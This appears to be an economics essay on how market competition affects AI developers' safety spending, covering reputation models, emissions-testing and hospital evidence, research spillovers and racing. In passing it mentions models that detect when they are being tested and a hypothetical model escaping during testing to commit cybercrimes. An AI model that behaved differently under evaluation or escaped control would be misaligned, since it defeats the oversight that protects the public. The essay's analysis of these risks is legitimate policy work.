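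All this concerns a single sale, but most firms hope their customers will return. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether that hope is enough to keep firms honest. They assumed that no court enforces promises about quality and that managers care only about money, so only the loss of future sales can deter cheating. They strengthened that deterrent by assuming that customers tell each other at once when a firm cheats and never buy its high-quality product again.

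Even so, a firm that sells at the competitive price will always cheat, because that price just covers its costs and leaves it no future profit to lose. Klein and Leffler conclude that a firm stays honest only if it charges enough above cost that it would lose more in future profits than it would gain by cheating once.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large that margin has to be. If c(q) is the cost of the promised quality, c(q₀) the cost of the worst quality that a firm can sell, and r the interest rate per period, the price is

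p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)].

In the example, a firm that promises middle safety but delivers low safety saves 2 per unit. At 10% interest, honesty is as profitable as cheating only if the margin is at least 0.2, which requires a price of at least 3.2. At a price of 3.2, a cheat earns 2.2 once, the 0.2 margin plus the saving of 2. An honest firm earns 0.2 now and 0.2 in every later period. Those later payments are worth 2 today, so its total is also 2.2.

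In Shapiro's model, new firms can't compete that margin away, because a newcomer has no reputation and must at first sell middle safety, which costs 3, at the price of low safety, which is 1. The margin of 0.2 per period is just enough to recover the resulting loss of 2. An established firm would gain nothing by cutting its price to 3.1, since buyers who understood its incentives would expect it to cheat. Many firms can therefore compete and still provide the safety they promise, as long as buyers distrust prices below 3.2.

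*Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* points out that buyers must know what it costs to produce the promised quality in order to tell whether a price leaves enough margin. Few customers of an AI developer know what it costs to answer a question, let alone to answer it safely.

Spending on hidden quality resembles prudential risk control, because in both cases a firm takes care to protect its future profits. A merger that raises margins can make promises of safety more believable, and a break-up that lowers margins can make them less believable. Klein and Leffler add that size itself may help, because friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from the same firm if it is large, so news of bad quality reaches its other customers sooner. Trout reports that in later models, too, reputation is less effective when there are more firms or their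 products are more alike.

A bank that takes too much risk may fail, whereas a firm that cheats on quality is punished by its customers, who leave only if they find out and care.

### Why reputation works badly for rare accidents

Customers may take years to find out how good a product is. In a 1980 draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, Shapiro extended the formula to buyers who learn about quality late or only by chance, and mentioned that they can find safety features hard to judge even after purchase.

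If buyers discover the cheating only after five periods, the firm in the example needs a margin of about 1.2 instead of 0.2, because it can collect the saving five times. If buyers have a one-in-ten chance of discovering the cheating in each period, the firm needs a margin of 2. If the chance is one in a hundred, it needs a margin of 20, which is as much as the product would be worth to the buyer who values it most, even if it caused no harm.

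Buyers would stop paying for middle safety long before that. It saves them 5 in expected harm and costs 2 more to produce than low safety, so they gain at most 3 per unit from it. Once the margin needed to keep a firm honest exceeds 3, they are better off buying the cheaper, low-safety version. This happens when the chance of discovery falls below one in 15 per period. Reputation can therefore give firms a reason to prevent faults that customers meet every month, but it gives them very little reason to prevent an accident that a careless firm might cause once in fifty years, however few rivals the firm has.

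A minimum standard reduces the gain from cheating. If a regulator banned the worst products, so that the cheapest legal one cost 2 to make instead of 1, a cheat would save only 1 per unit instead of 2. Every margin just calculated would halve. Customers who wanted high quality would pay less for it, but those who preferred the cheapest version could no longer buy it.

### Evidence from emissions tests and hospitals

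These theories allow competition to help or harm, and the evidence is also mixed. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since garages can't compete on price, they compete on service, and most drivers want their cars to pass.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate 0.07 percentage points higher, or 0.089 points after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so the paper estimates that this increase means about one in every hundred cars that should fail passes instead.

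Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating, because cars in busy areas might just be in better condition. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of city governments and power companies, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Federal rules made it easier to pass cars fraudulently if they were built before 2001, and the effect of competition appeared only in those cars. New stations, which needed to win customers, responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones. Drivers whose cars failed were also 11% less likely to return the next year.

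This is strong evidence that competition causes some cheating, but not that it causes most of it. Earlier studies, mainly of an older kind of test, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently, and one more rival raises that share only a little.

Carmakers have cheated under competitive pressure too. Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Chopra and co-authors estimated cars' actual emissions from a more reliable source than laboratory tests. They measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models on sale, and linked fiercer competition to more cheating.

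The evidence from hospitals is more hopeful, at least when their prices are fixed. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, local public agencies in England bargained with hospitals over price and quantity before 2006, and doctors referred patients to the hospitals available. A reform that year fixed the price of each treatment and gave patients a choice of five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how results changed at hospitals with many potential rivals and at those with few. After the reform, patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and treating them cost no more.

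Researchers on this question often use deaths after heart attacks, because people having a heart attack don't choose their hospital. If they did, the best hospitals might attract the sickest patients and look worse than they were. In *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018) re-examined the reform using individual records from 2002 to 2010 for 288,279 patients with heart attacks, 214,103 with strokes and 91,005 with broken hips. As their title indicates, the effects differed between groups, so we can't assume that competition improved every kind of care.

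The result was worse in the 1990s, when English hospitals also competed on price by negotiating with public purchasers. *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004) found that hospitals with more competition had higher death rates after heart attacks, though the difference was small. Nobody published hospitals' death rates until 1999, so purchasers could easily compare hospitals' prices but not their death rates.

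The contrast between the two periods fits the theory well. A hospital with a fixed price can attract patients only by offering better care, and it has reason to do so if the price exceeds the cost of treating them. A hospital that negotiates its price can win a contract by charging less and then spend less on aspects of care that the purchaser doesn't see. But the periods also differed in other ways. Gaynor and colleagues studied a reform, so their evidence is stronger than a comparison of hospitals that happened to have more or fewer rivals.

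Because prices were fixed, New York's testing stations found other ways to compete for drivers who wanted a certificate, as England's hospitals did for patients who wanted to survive. AI developers set their own prices, as English hospitals did in the 1990s, so the hospitals of that period are probably the closer comparison for any kind of safety that customers can't see.

### What buyers of AI can see

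Business customers can judge much of an AI model's quality themselves. They can try it on their own work before signing a contract, and compare its price and published test scores with those of rival models. After a few months they will know how often it gets facts wrong or refuses a reasonable request. Individual subscribers can do some of this, though less carefully. For errors that customers see regularly, there is no obvious reason why having fewer developers would make models safer.

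Trout's examples of AI accidents show how limited customers' knowledge of a model's safety is. A person harmed by following a model's bad advice may switch to another model, and such mistakes are common enough for a model to gain a reputation. If an AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a company's main platform, the company will notice, but it had little chance of seeing the danger beforehand. If a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers, the developer's customers may suffer no harm. Their product works as well as before, and they can learn of the escape only from the news.

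Customers also cannot inspect how well a developer guards its model weights or screens other people's conversations. Independent grades, such as those of the Future of Life Institute, reduce the problem, but the graders have to rely heavily on what developers disclose. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests, so a developer might struggle to prove to a sceptical buyer that its model is safe.

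Many people don't know whose model they are using, because they reach it through another company's app. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers can't identify the maker of a bad product, every firm in the industry loses some of their trust. The firm that made the product then bears only part of the loss.

Customers would rather not have some of the safety measures they notice. A filter that stops a novice from making a weapon may also block a chemist's request, and the chemist will see that as a defect. When the US government dropped Anthropic, it knew about the company's limits and wanted fewer of them. It was more like a driver looking for a lenient garage than a patient looking for a good hospital. A developer with more rivals has more reason to worry about losing such a customer.

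Outsiders could make more of the useful kind of safety visible. Trout suggests that insurers are well placed to certify AI products or back warranties, because they lose money if they misjudge the risk. Car insurers already fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Drivers can use those ratings to protect themselves, but a rating of how well an AI developer prevents catastrophes would mostly concern the safety of people who are not its customers.

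## Safety spending as research

A carmaker pays for brakes on every car it sells, but it designs them only once. The standard result, that visible safety doesn't depend on the number of firms, assumes that all safety is a per-unit cost, like the brakes. Research is a fixed cost, like the design. It may also fail, and if it succeeds, rivals may copy it.

### Inventing a test and running it

Governments count research and subsidise it, so officials have had to define it. The international standard is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015). An activity counts as research and development only if it meets five criteria:

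- Novel: it aims at findings that are new to the firm and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering don't count.
- Creative: it starts from original ideas, and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
- Uncertain: nobody can say at the outset exactly what will come of it, what it will cost or how long it will take.
- Systematic: someone plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
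- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use or repeat the result. A company may keep it secret, but has to record it for its own researchers.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its models could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and no good test exists. Its staff have to work out which tasks distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, and they may find after six months that none of the tasks they tried does. If they plan the project properly and write up the method, the work meets all five criteria.

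Running the finished test on each new model probably doesn't count as research, because the OECD excludes routine tests even when research staff carry them out. A laboratory that checks products against a standard is doing research only when it devises new or substantially better ways of testing. But the OECD counts the first three phases of clinical trials as research, by convention, and these take place before a drug's maker has permission to manufacture it. A developer could argue that testing an unreleased model is more like a drug trial than a routine blood test.

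American rules make a similar distinction. According to KPMG, under ASC 730, the accounting standard for research costs, companies count the design, construction and testing of preproduction models as research, but not routine alterations to existing products, even if these are improvements. The IRS's *Revised ASC 730 Directive* lists quality control among the costs that companies must exclude when they claim the research tax credit. Under the tax regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), quality-control testing does not include tests of whether a product's design is appropriate.

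Under that last rule, a test's purpose matters more than its novelty. A developer that runs an old test on a new model to decide whether it needs more safeguards is arguably checking the model's design. If the developer repeats the test every week on a model already on sale, to make sure nothing has changed, that is quality control. The work can become research again once models recognise the test, because someone then has to invent a better one.

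The effect of competition on safety spending depends more on whether the spending is a fixed cost and whether rivals can use the results than on its official label. Inventing a test and running it on a new model are both fixed costs, but only the invention is of much use to rivals. If one developer publishes a good test for virus-making skills, every other developer can run it, but they can learn little about their own models from the first developer's score.

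### When a safer design takes luck

Daughety and Reinganum (1995), in *Product Safety*, treat safety as the uncertain result of research. A firm pays to develop a design, finds out how dangerous it is, and then decides whether to sell it or try again. In the earlier working version (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992), each attempt is a random draw from a fixed range of risks, and the firm can always go back to the safest design it has found.

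Suppose, as an invented example, that a design's risk of injury is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 10%. Each percentage point of risk costs the firm $1 million in profit, and each attempt at a new design costs $800,000. If the firm's best design so far has a risk of 4%, another attempt has a 40% chance of beating it, by two points on average. The attempt is worth 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, which equals its cost. The firm therefore keeps trying until it finds a design with a risk of 4% or less, and the designs it sells have an average risk of 2%.

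Daughety and Reinganum model a monopolist, so their model can't compare market structures, but the same arithmetic gives a hint of how a smaller firm might behave. A firm with half the sales would lose only $500,000 for each percentage point of risk, while each attempt would still cost it $800,000. It would stop once a design's risk was 5.7% or lower, and its designs would have an average risk of 2.8%.

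If buyers can't see how safe the product is, the firm accepts riskier designs than it otherwise would. It may even do research to make the product less safe, if a safer product costs more to make and the firm pays for little of the harm. Daughety and Reinganum give the example of a very safe drug that comes from a rare and expensive plant. Its maker may keep researching until it finds a synthetic version that is much cheaper and somewhat more dangerous. An AI developer that looks for a cheaper way to screen conversations could end up with one that misses more, and the search would still appear in its accounts as safety research.

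A firm that bears enough of the harm to want a safer design would welcome a minimum standard. It signals safety by charging a low price, and it has to cut the price more when the worst possible design is more dangerous. Banning the worst designs lets the firm cut its price less, so a safe design becomes more profitable and the firm does more research to find one.

### Fewer sales to pay for the laboratory

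A later paper by Daughety and Reinganum, *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (2006), compares markets with different numbers of firms. It treats safety as a fixed cost. Before selling anything, each firm chooses a level of safety x, at a cost of t for each unit of x. This spending always works, whereas its result in the earlier model was a random draw. All the firms then see what their rivals have chosen and decide how much to produce.

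As before, c(x) is the cost of making one unit and h(x) the expected harm from it. If buyers would pay P for a harmless unit, a firm that sells q units earns

[P − c(x) − h(x)] × q − t × x.

More safety lowers c(x) + h(x), and the firm gains that reduction on every unit it sells. A monopolist adds safety until one more unit of safety would save no more than t across all its sales. It therefore chooses less safety than the level that minimises c(x) + h(x), which it would choose if safety were only a per-unit cost.

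If more firms enter, each sells less. A given improvement then saves each firm less money, but the laboratory costs the same, so every firm spends less on safety. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect a break-up to reduce safety effort, and it applies even if no firm is short of money or afraid of failure.

As it becomes easier for buyers to switch between products, safety first falls and then partly recovers. When products are unrelated, each firm is a monopolist in its own market. As they become more alike, rivals take some of each firm's sales, and the return on safety falls. But similarity also gives a firm a new reason to invest, because a safer product draws buyers from its rivals, which respond by producing less. Economists call this business stealing. When products are very close substitutes, this incentive grows faster than the original return shrinks, so safety rises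 again, though never back to the monopolist's level.

The rise can be small. Similarity ranges from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Under Daughety and Reinganum's formulas, with five firms and at any given level of c(x) + h(x), the return on a little more safety is 58% of a monopolist's when similarity is 0.5. It falls to 54% at 0.8 and rises to only 56% at 1.

Less safety per firm may still be enough, however. When five firms each run a laboratory, the public pays for all five, and part of each laboratory's effect is to move customers from one firm to another. Daughety and Reinganum compare the firms' choices with what a planner would choose if it could set safety but not output or the number of firms. As more firms enter, the planner also wants less safety from each. Daughety and Reinganum's formulas imply that five firms spend more on safety than the planner would like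 once similarity passes about 0.6.

That result assumes that firms compete by deciding how much to produce. If they compete on price, a firm's investment in safety leads its rivals to cut their prices. This reduces the firm's gain from the investment and makes it more likely that firms will invest too little in safety. AI developers post prices and change them often, so price competition may describe them better.

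There is little evidence on whether firms behave this way. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control in more concentrated industries, and later work that contradicts it.

### One project, one firm or five

An example shows how much the number of firms can matter. Suppose the price of a product falls by $1 for every million units sold. If sales were close to zero, a firm would make $120 on each unit after subtracting production costs and expected harm. A research project costs $40 million and cuts the expected harm by $1 a unit. The firm gets this saving because either buyers notice the improvement or the firm pays for the harm.

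A monopolist sells 60 million units at a margin of $60 each and earns $3.6 billion. After the project, it sells 60.5 million units at a margin of $60.50. Its profit rises by about $60 million, which is more than the project costs, so the monopolist goes ahead.

If five equal firms sell identical products and each decides how much to produce, each sells 20 million units at a margin of $20 and earns $400 million. A firm that pays for the project and keeps the result to itself raises its profit by only $34 million, to $434 million, partly because it sells a third as much as the monopolist. It therefore turns the project down. If all five firms can use the result, each gains $6.7 million.

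| Number of firms | Gain to a firm that keeps the result | Gain to each firm if all use it | Gain to all the firms if all use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| 2 | $54 million | $27 million | $54 million |
| 5 | $34 million | $6.7 million | $33 million |

With two firms, the project still goes ahead if each can keep its result secret. Going from one developer to two may therefore do less damage than going from two to five, though the number of developers at which firms give up depends on the project's cost.

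The five firms' refusal is a loss to the public. If they all used the result, their customers would gain $84 million through lower prices and greater safety, and the firms would gain $33 million. The total, $117 million, is nearly three times what the project costs. The project would be worth less under monopoly, $90 million, because a monopolist sells fewer units, so the research would do the most good in the market where no firm will pay for it.

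### Arrow and Schumpeter

The apparent advantage of large firms in this example reverses if an inventor owns the improvement and licenses it to the whole industry. Suppose the industry is perfectly competitive and firms sell 120 million units at no profit. An inventor patents the same improvement and licenses it to every firm for just under $1 a unit. The inventor collects almost $120 million, about twice what the monopolist would gain from it.

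Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention because it sells fewer units and because the invention will partly replace its existing profit, whereas a newcomer has no existing profit to lose. This comparison assumes that the inventor can charge everyone who uses the idea, which Arrow thought was usually impossible. Once an idea is public, people can use it without paying, so private firms will tend to invest too little in research under any market structure, including competitive ones.

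Schumpeter (1942), in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, had taken a more favorable view of large firms. They have the money to pay for research and some assurance of keeping the rewards, and Schumpeter thought they had done more for economic progress than small firms in perfect competition. Even a monopolist had to keep innovating, because a new product might destroy its business.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, suggested that competition can either encourage or discourage innovation, depending on how close the firms in an industry are technologically. If two firms are level, tougher competition squeezes the profits of both, which gives each more reason to innovate to get ahead. If one is far behind, tougher competition reduces what it would earn by catching up, so it may stop trying. The first effect tends to dominate when competition is weak and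 the second when it is fierce, so innovation rises with competition and then falls, in an upside-down U.

"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" found this inverted U in data on 311 listed British firms from 1973 to 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Because innovation may itself widen a firm's margins, the paper also used changes in competition that came from outside the firms, such as the European single market and the Thatcher government's privatisations.

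Later tests have produced conflicting results. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition*, reanalysed the same data and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States reformed its patent courts. Before the break, more competition was associated with more innovation, but afterwards there was no clear relationship. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers, while Correa and Ornaghi (2014), also using American data, found a positive one. Because the results vary so much with the country, period and method, they don't establish whether the curve exists or where AI developers would fall on it.

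Shapiro's *Did Arrow Hit the Bull's Eye?* (2012) offers a more useful way to combine Arrow's and Schumpeter's arguments. He asks how a merger or break-up changes three things. Contestability is how many sales a firm can win or protect by offering something better. Appropriability is how much of the benefit it keeps. Synergies are what firms can do together that they couldn't do apart. Arrow's argument is mostly about contestability and Schumpeter's is mostly about appropriability, so they conflict less than they seem to.

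Safety research by AI developers is fairly poor at winning customers or giving a developer an advantage that competitors can't copy. Few customers change supplier because of a discovery about how to detect deception in models, and competitors can use that discovery as soon as they read about it. The best argument for large developers is probably that they have the models, experts and computing power in one place. Research on the most capable models requires access to them, and a break-up might separate the people who understand a model from the computing power needed to study it.

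### More research, but on what?

These arguments all concern how much research firms do. AI developers do an enormous amount, mostly to make models more capable. If competition made them double their research and spend all the extra money on capability, an economist who measures innovation by counting patents would consider that a success, even though safety might be worse.

Bryan and Lemus (2017) found in *The Direction of Innovation* that competition can push firms towards the wrong research projects. Firms may race for easy projects because someone else will otherwise take them, and neglect projects whose main value lies in later discoveries that other firms will build on them.

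A race can change the order in which a laboratory does its research. Suppose a laboratory can finish one project a year. A new safety method would earn it $110 million and a new capability $100 million, but only the first firm to finish each project is paid. With no rivals, it starts with the safety method and finishes both within two years. Now suppose a rival will finish the capability project next year but isn't interested in safety. The laboratory does the capability project first, because it can still be the first to finish the safety method afterwards. This only delays the safety method by a year, but that year could matter a great deal if the new capability is what makes the method necessary.

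Bryan and Lemus also show that patents and prizes may not correct the direction of research, and can make it worse. To set the right reward for the project a firm chose, a government would need to know the value of the projects the firm passed over, and nobody has carried those out.

A model that treats safety and capability as separate choices gives a more mixed result. In *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019), each firm decides how novel and how safe its product will be before it sells anything. With more firms, each chooses less of both, because each has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. A break-up might then slow the growth of capability as well as safety research, and slower growth would leave less capability to make safe. The firms in this model don't race, however. A firm slightly behind still sells a slightly less novel product, whereas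 an AI developer may believe that second place is worth very little.

Trout argues that if being first with a new capability brings a lasting advantage and being first with a safety method doesn't, competition can reduce safety's share of research, or even the total amount of safety research. As a sign that this has happened, Trout cites a survey of machine-learning experts in which 70% wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. The survey is decent evidence that people in the field think safety research is neglected, but it can't show that competition is the reason, since a single developer with no rivals might neglect it too.

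### What racing does to the quality of research

A race may also lower the quality of the research firms choose to do. Hill and Stein (2025) tested this in *Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that keeps working to improve its structure risks losing that credit to another team.

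Structural biology is unusually good for this purpose because there are objective measures of how well a finished structure fits the experimental data. Researchers deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records these measures and the dates when each team collected its data and deposited its structure. Hill and Stein could therefore see how long each team had worked on a structure and how good it was.

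Hill and Stein couldn't see directly how much competition each team expected, so they estimated how important each structure looked before work on it began. They did this by using its known characteristics to predict how many citations it would receive. Structures that looked more important attracted more competing teams. Teams finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance over two months faster than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

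Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are just harder to work on by looking at structural genomics groups, whose funders paid them to map a wide range of proteins and who had less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, these groups' work on important proteins should have been just as poor. The link between importance and low quality was much weaker for them, which is good evidence that racing causes a large part of the link.

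It is less clear how far this applies to AI. The biologists were competing for credit, and their poor work resulted in a less accurate description of a protein, not a dangerous product. A better structure can also replace a rushed one later, which limits the damage. But the study shows skilled people cutting corners on research they know to be important, for fear that someone else will finish first. An AI developer deciding whether to spend two more months on a test before a release faces much the same choice. The pressure also depends on how close the nearest rival is, so a market with two evenly matched developers could be more rushed than one with a clear leader and ten followers.

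### When everyone can use the result

Trout argues that developers do too little AI safety research because it has both features that make firms in the five-firm example refuse the project. The cost is upfront and doesn't depend on sales, and much of the benefit spills over to rivals. Spillovers also weaken business stealing, since a firm can't win customers from competitors with an improvement they also have. In the example, spillovers reduce the gain from $34 million to $6.7 million.

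Trout doesn't claim that all safety research is like this. Developers have worked hard to refine reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and has become part of the product. The shortage is more likely in exploratory work, such as attempts to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. That work needs scientific breakthroughs, and nobody knows which firm would profit from them.

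The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory and on what economists have found about other kinds of research. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to rivals. Developers also publish much of it voluntarily, which is odd if spillovers only hurt them. This may be partly because a developer can lose its business through someone else's accident. A safety method protects the firm that invented it when a careless rival adopts it, which isn't true of a method for making models more capable. This gives developers a reason to share their findings, and perhaps some extra reason to do the research.

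Economists' standard answer to spillovers is that firms can do the research together. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that compete for customers but may coordinate their research. In their model, coordination increases research if more than half of the benefit of each firm's work leaks to the other. If less than half leaks, coordination reduces research, because the firms stop spending money on it to take each other's customers.

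The five-firm example shows how joint research helps and where it stops helping. Suppose the project costs $30 million instead of $40 million. If results stay secret, each firm gains more than $30 million by doing the project, whatever the others do. All five do it, spending $150 million in total to learn the same thing, and each ends up $23 million worse off. If results leak at once, no firm does the project. A joint laboratory solves both problems, since each firm pays $6 million and gains $6.7 million.

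At the original cost of $40 million, each firm's share would be $8 million, and the firms wouldn't fund the joint laboratory either. Together they would gain only $33 million, because competition passes most of the benefit on to their customers. Joint research can therefore correct for spillovers between firms, but it can't make firms pay for benefits that go to someone else. Any project that costs between $33 million and $117 million would be worth its cost to the public but not to the five firms, even if they acted together.

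Trout suggests that compulsory insurance could create such a laboratory. A law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect make them partners in safety research. The mutual would keep more of the benefit of that research than any one developer could, because it would pay for accidents at all of them. Trout's model is the crash-rating institute, which three large car insurers could agree to fund more easily than millions of drivers could.

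A single laboratory would have no rival to rush it, but it would also have fewer independent ideas about what to try. Trout concedes that an insurer would have little reason to fund entirely new ways of building AI, since these would not make its customers' existing products safer. Public grants would still have to pay for that work, and Trout also thinks the shortage is most likely there. Developers would also need to be sure that competition law allowed them to cooperate.

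## Harm to outsiders and the case for a fourth category

A factory that puts a filter on its chimney mostly protects its neighbours. The filter doesn't improve the factory's goods, and the factory might do fine without it, so the spending is hard to describe as product quality or risk control. Buying a filter off the shelf isn't research either. Some AI safety spending looks similar. The safeguards against biological weapons that Bengio and colleagues describe, for example, mostly protect people who have never bought anything from the developers.

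### Accidents that hurt customers and accidents that hurt others

Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how large and frequent the harm is. Product accidents hurt customers, and non-product accidents hurt outsiders. A large accident does more than $100 million of damage, happens rarely and happens suddenly. The AI examples are Trout's:

| | Customers are hurt | Outsiders are hurt |
|---|---|---|
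| Small and frequent | Someone follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material |
| Large and rare | One firm's AI coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down another firm's core platform | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it |

Small harms can add up to a large bill, as in Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A platform that shuts down also hurts its users, who may never have dealt with the AI developer.

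The table leaves out deliberate misuse because Trout is interested in insurance, and people can't insure their own intentional attacks. But developers spend a lot on preventing misuse, and the attacker may be a customer. In that case, a safeguard that protects outsiders makes the product worse for the person paying for it.

### Why firms take more care of customers

Customers pay less for a product they expect to be dangerous, but outsiders aren't buying it, so the firm loses no sales by putting them at risk. Trout concludes that legal liability matters much more for outsiders than for customers, whom the market already protects to some extent.

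The earlier example of a product with three levels of safety shows the difference. Suppose that each unit now harms outsiders as well as its buyer:

| Safety | Cost per unit | Harm to the buyer | Harm to outsiders | Total without outsiders | Total with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Middle | 3 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| High | 8 | 3 | 2 | 11 | 13 |

A firm that never pays for harm to outsiders chooses middle safety, whether or not it has competitors, although high safety would be best for society as a whole. Harm to outsiders therefore explains why safety is too low, but it doesn't by itself explain why competition would lower it.

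Competition does change how much firms sell. As before, a monopolist sells 6 units and a perfectly competitive industry sells 12, so harm to outsiders doubles from 60 to 120. The extra units were worth having when only buyers were at risk, but now each unit costs society 18 in all, and buyers value only the first two that highly. Compared with having no product at all, society loses 6 under monopoly and 48 under perfect competition.

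If firms have to pay for all the harm they do, they choose high safety. The monopolist then sells 3.5 units and the competitive industry sells 7. The public gains about 18 under monopoly and 24.5 under competition. In this example, breaking up the monopolist is a good idea only if firms are liable.

Trout notes that in the simplest models, too, competition doesn't reduce care for outsiders if firms are liable. Competition can reduce care through its effects on research, or if courts hold all firms to the same standard even though care costs some of them more than others. A firm that could cheaply take more care has no reason to exceed the standard, while a firm for which care is expensive has to take too much. The standard also shifts sales between them.

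### Dafoe and a critic on what competition does to safety

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance, has argued online with a critic about whether outside harm is the whole problem. Dafoe had written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners when safety reduces performance. The critic answered that competition often encourages safety instead. Makers of cars and baby products advertise safety because customers will pay for it. The critic thought that when competition does lead firms to leave out a safety feature, it is usually because customers don't think the feature is worth the price. Someone else pointed out that carmakers took decades to make seat belts standard. The critic replied that Ford had once offered them for $27 and only 2% of its buyers took them.

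The critic did expect competition to make AI less safe, but only because AI can harm people who neither develop nor buy it. The critic thought AI safety wouldn't be a big problem if advanced AI could kill only its developers and their customers.

Dafoe replied that they meant different things by safety. He meant the safety of the developer, and perhaps of the world, rather than that of a customer choosing a product. Because a safer system is often also a better one, he suggested counting only the safety that remains after conditioning on performance. This residual safety does nothing to help a firm win, so it excludes good brakes if they help sell cars.

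Dafoe also defined competitive pressure as how much a firm's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more in winning and its rival's investment stays the same. The pressure is zero in a lottery, very low for a firm so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference, and can be high when two rivals are level. As pressure rises, some firms drop out and the others put more into winning and less into everything else they value. He argued that this can happen even if a firm is risking only its own safety.

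An invented example supports him. Two developers compete for a $1 billion prize, and each decides how much risk to take. They start with equal chances of winning, and a developer's chance rises by 0.625 percentage points for each percentage point of risk it takes beyond its rival's. An accident costs the winner the whole prize and hurts nobody else.

If neither takes any risk, each can expect $500 million. But either could then raise its chance of winning to about 56%, and its expected gain to $506 million, by taking a 10% risk. The other has the same incentive, so each ends up taking a 20% risk. Their chances of winning are equal again, but each now expects only $400 million. If each percentage point of risk raised the chance of winning by half a point or less, neither would take any.

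The critic could answer that each firm still harms someone outside it, namely its rival. Dafoe himself says that whatever a firm does to improve its chance of winning reduces the other's. The critic is also right that if only the two developers lost money, the public would have little reason to worry. But the race alone was enough to produce the 20% risk, and the same risk would be a serious public problem if an accident could hurt other people.

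Residual safety is a useful idea, but it nearly settles the argument by definition. If safety means whatever doesn't help a firm win, then a firm that tries harder to win will spend less on it, provided it can use the money for either. We would like to know how much of safety is residual, which depends on customers and the law. Seat belts were residual for nearly all of Ford's buyers when they were optional, but a law that requires them makes them a condition of selling the car. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute roughly measures residual research, since it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability.

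### Do factories with more rivals pollute more?

Pollution control is the best-studied form of spending to protect outsiders, and researchers disagree about how competition affects it. According to Trout, Farber and Martin's *Market Structure and Pollution Control under Imperfect Surveillance* (1986) found that industries dominated by fewer firms invest more in measures such as treating wastewater and recycling toxic chemicals. But Polemis and Stengos, in *Does Competition Prevent Industrial Pollution?* (2018), describe that work as theoretical. They add that concentrated industries such as steel and oil refining usually face strict environmental rules, so a correlation could be due more to regulation than to competition.

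Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, found the opposite using data on thousands of American industrial facilities in hundreds of industries. According to Polemis and Stengos, the data had more than 80,000 observations from five years between 1987 and 2007, and the method allowed for fixed differences. Simon and Prince measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so four equal firms give 25% and five give 20%. A facility's toxic releases were nearly 2% lower for each percentage point drop in concentration. On that estimate, going from four equal firms to five would cut each facility's releases by almost 10%.

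A facility can release less pollution by producing less, without being more careful. Simon and Prince found suggestive evidence of both lower output and more pollution control, and no evidence that total pollution rose. They also found no evidence that customers' dislike of pollution explained the result, which counts against treating pollution control as product quality.

Polemis and Stengos studied 2,461 facilities in six years between 1987 and 2012 and allowed the effect of market concentration on pollution to change direction. They found that pollution rises with market concentration up to a point and then falls. If they are right, a break-up could make an industry cleaner or dirtier, depending on how concentrated it was before.

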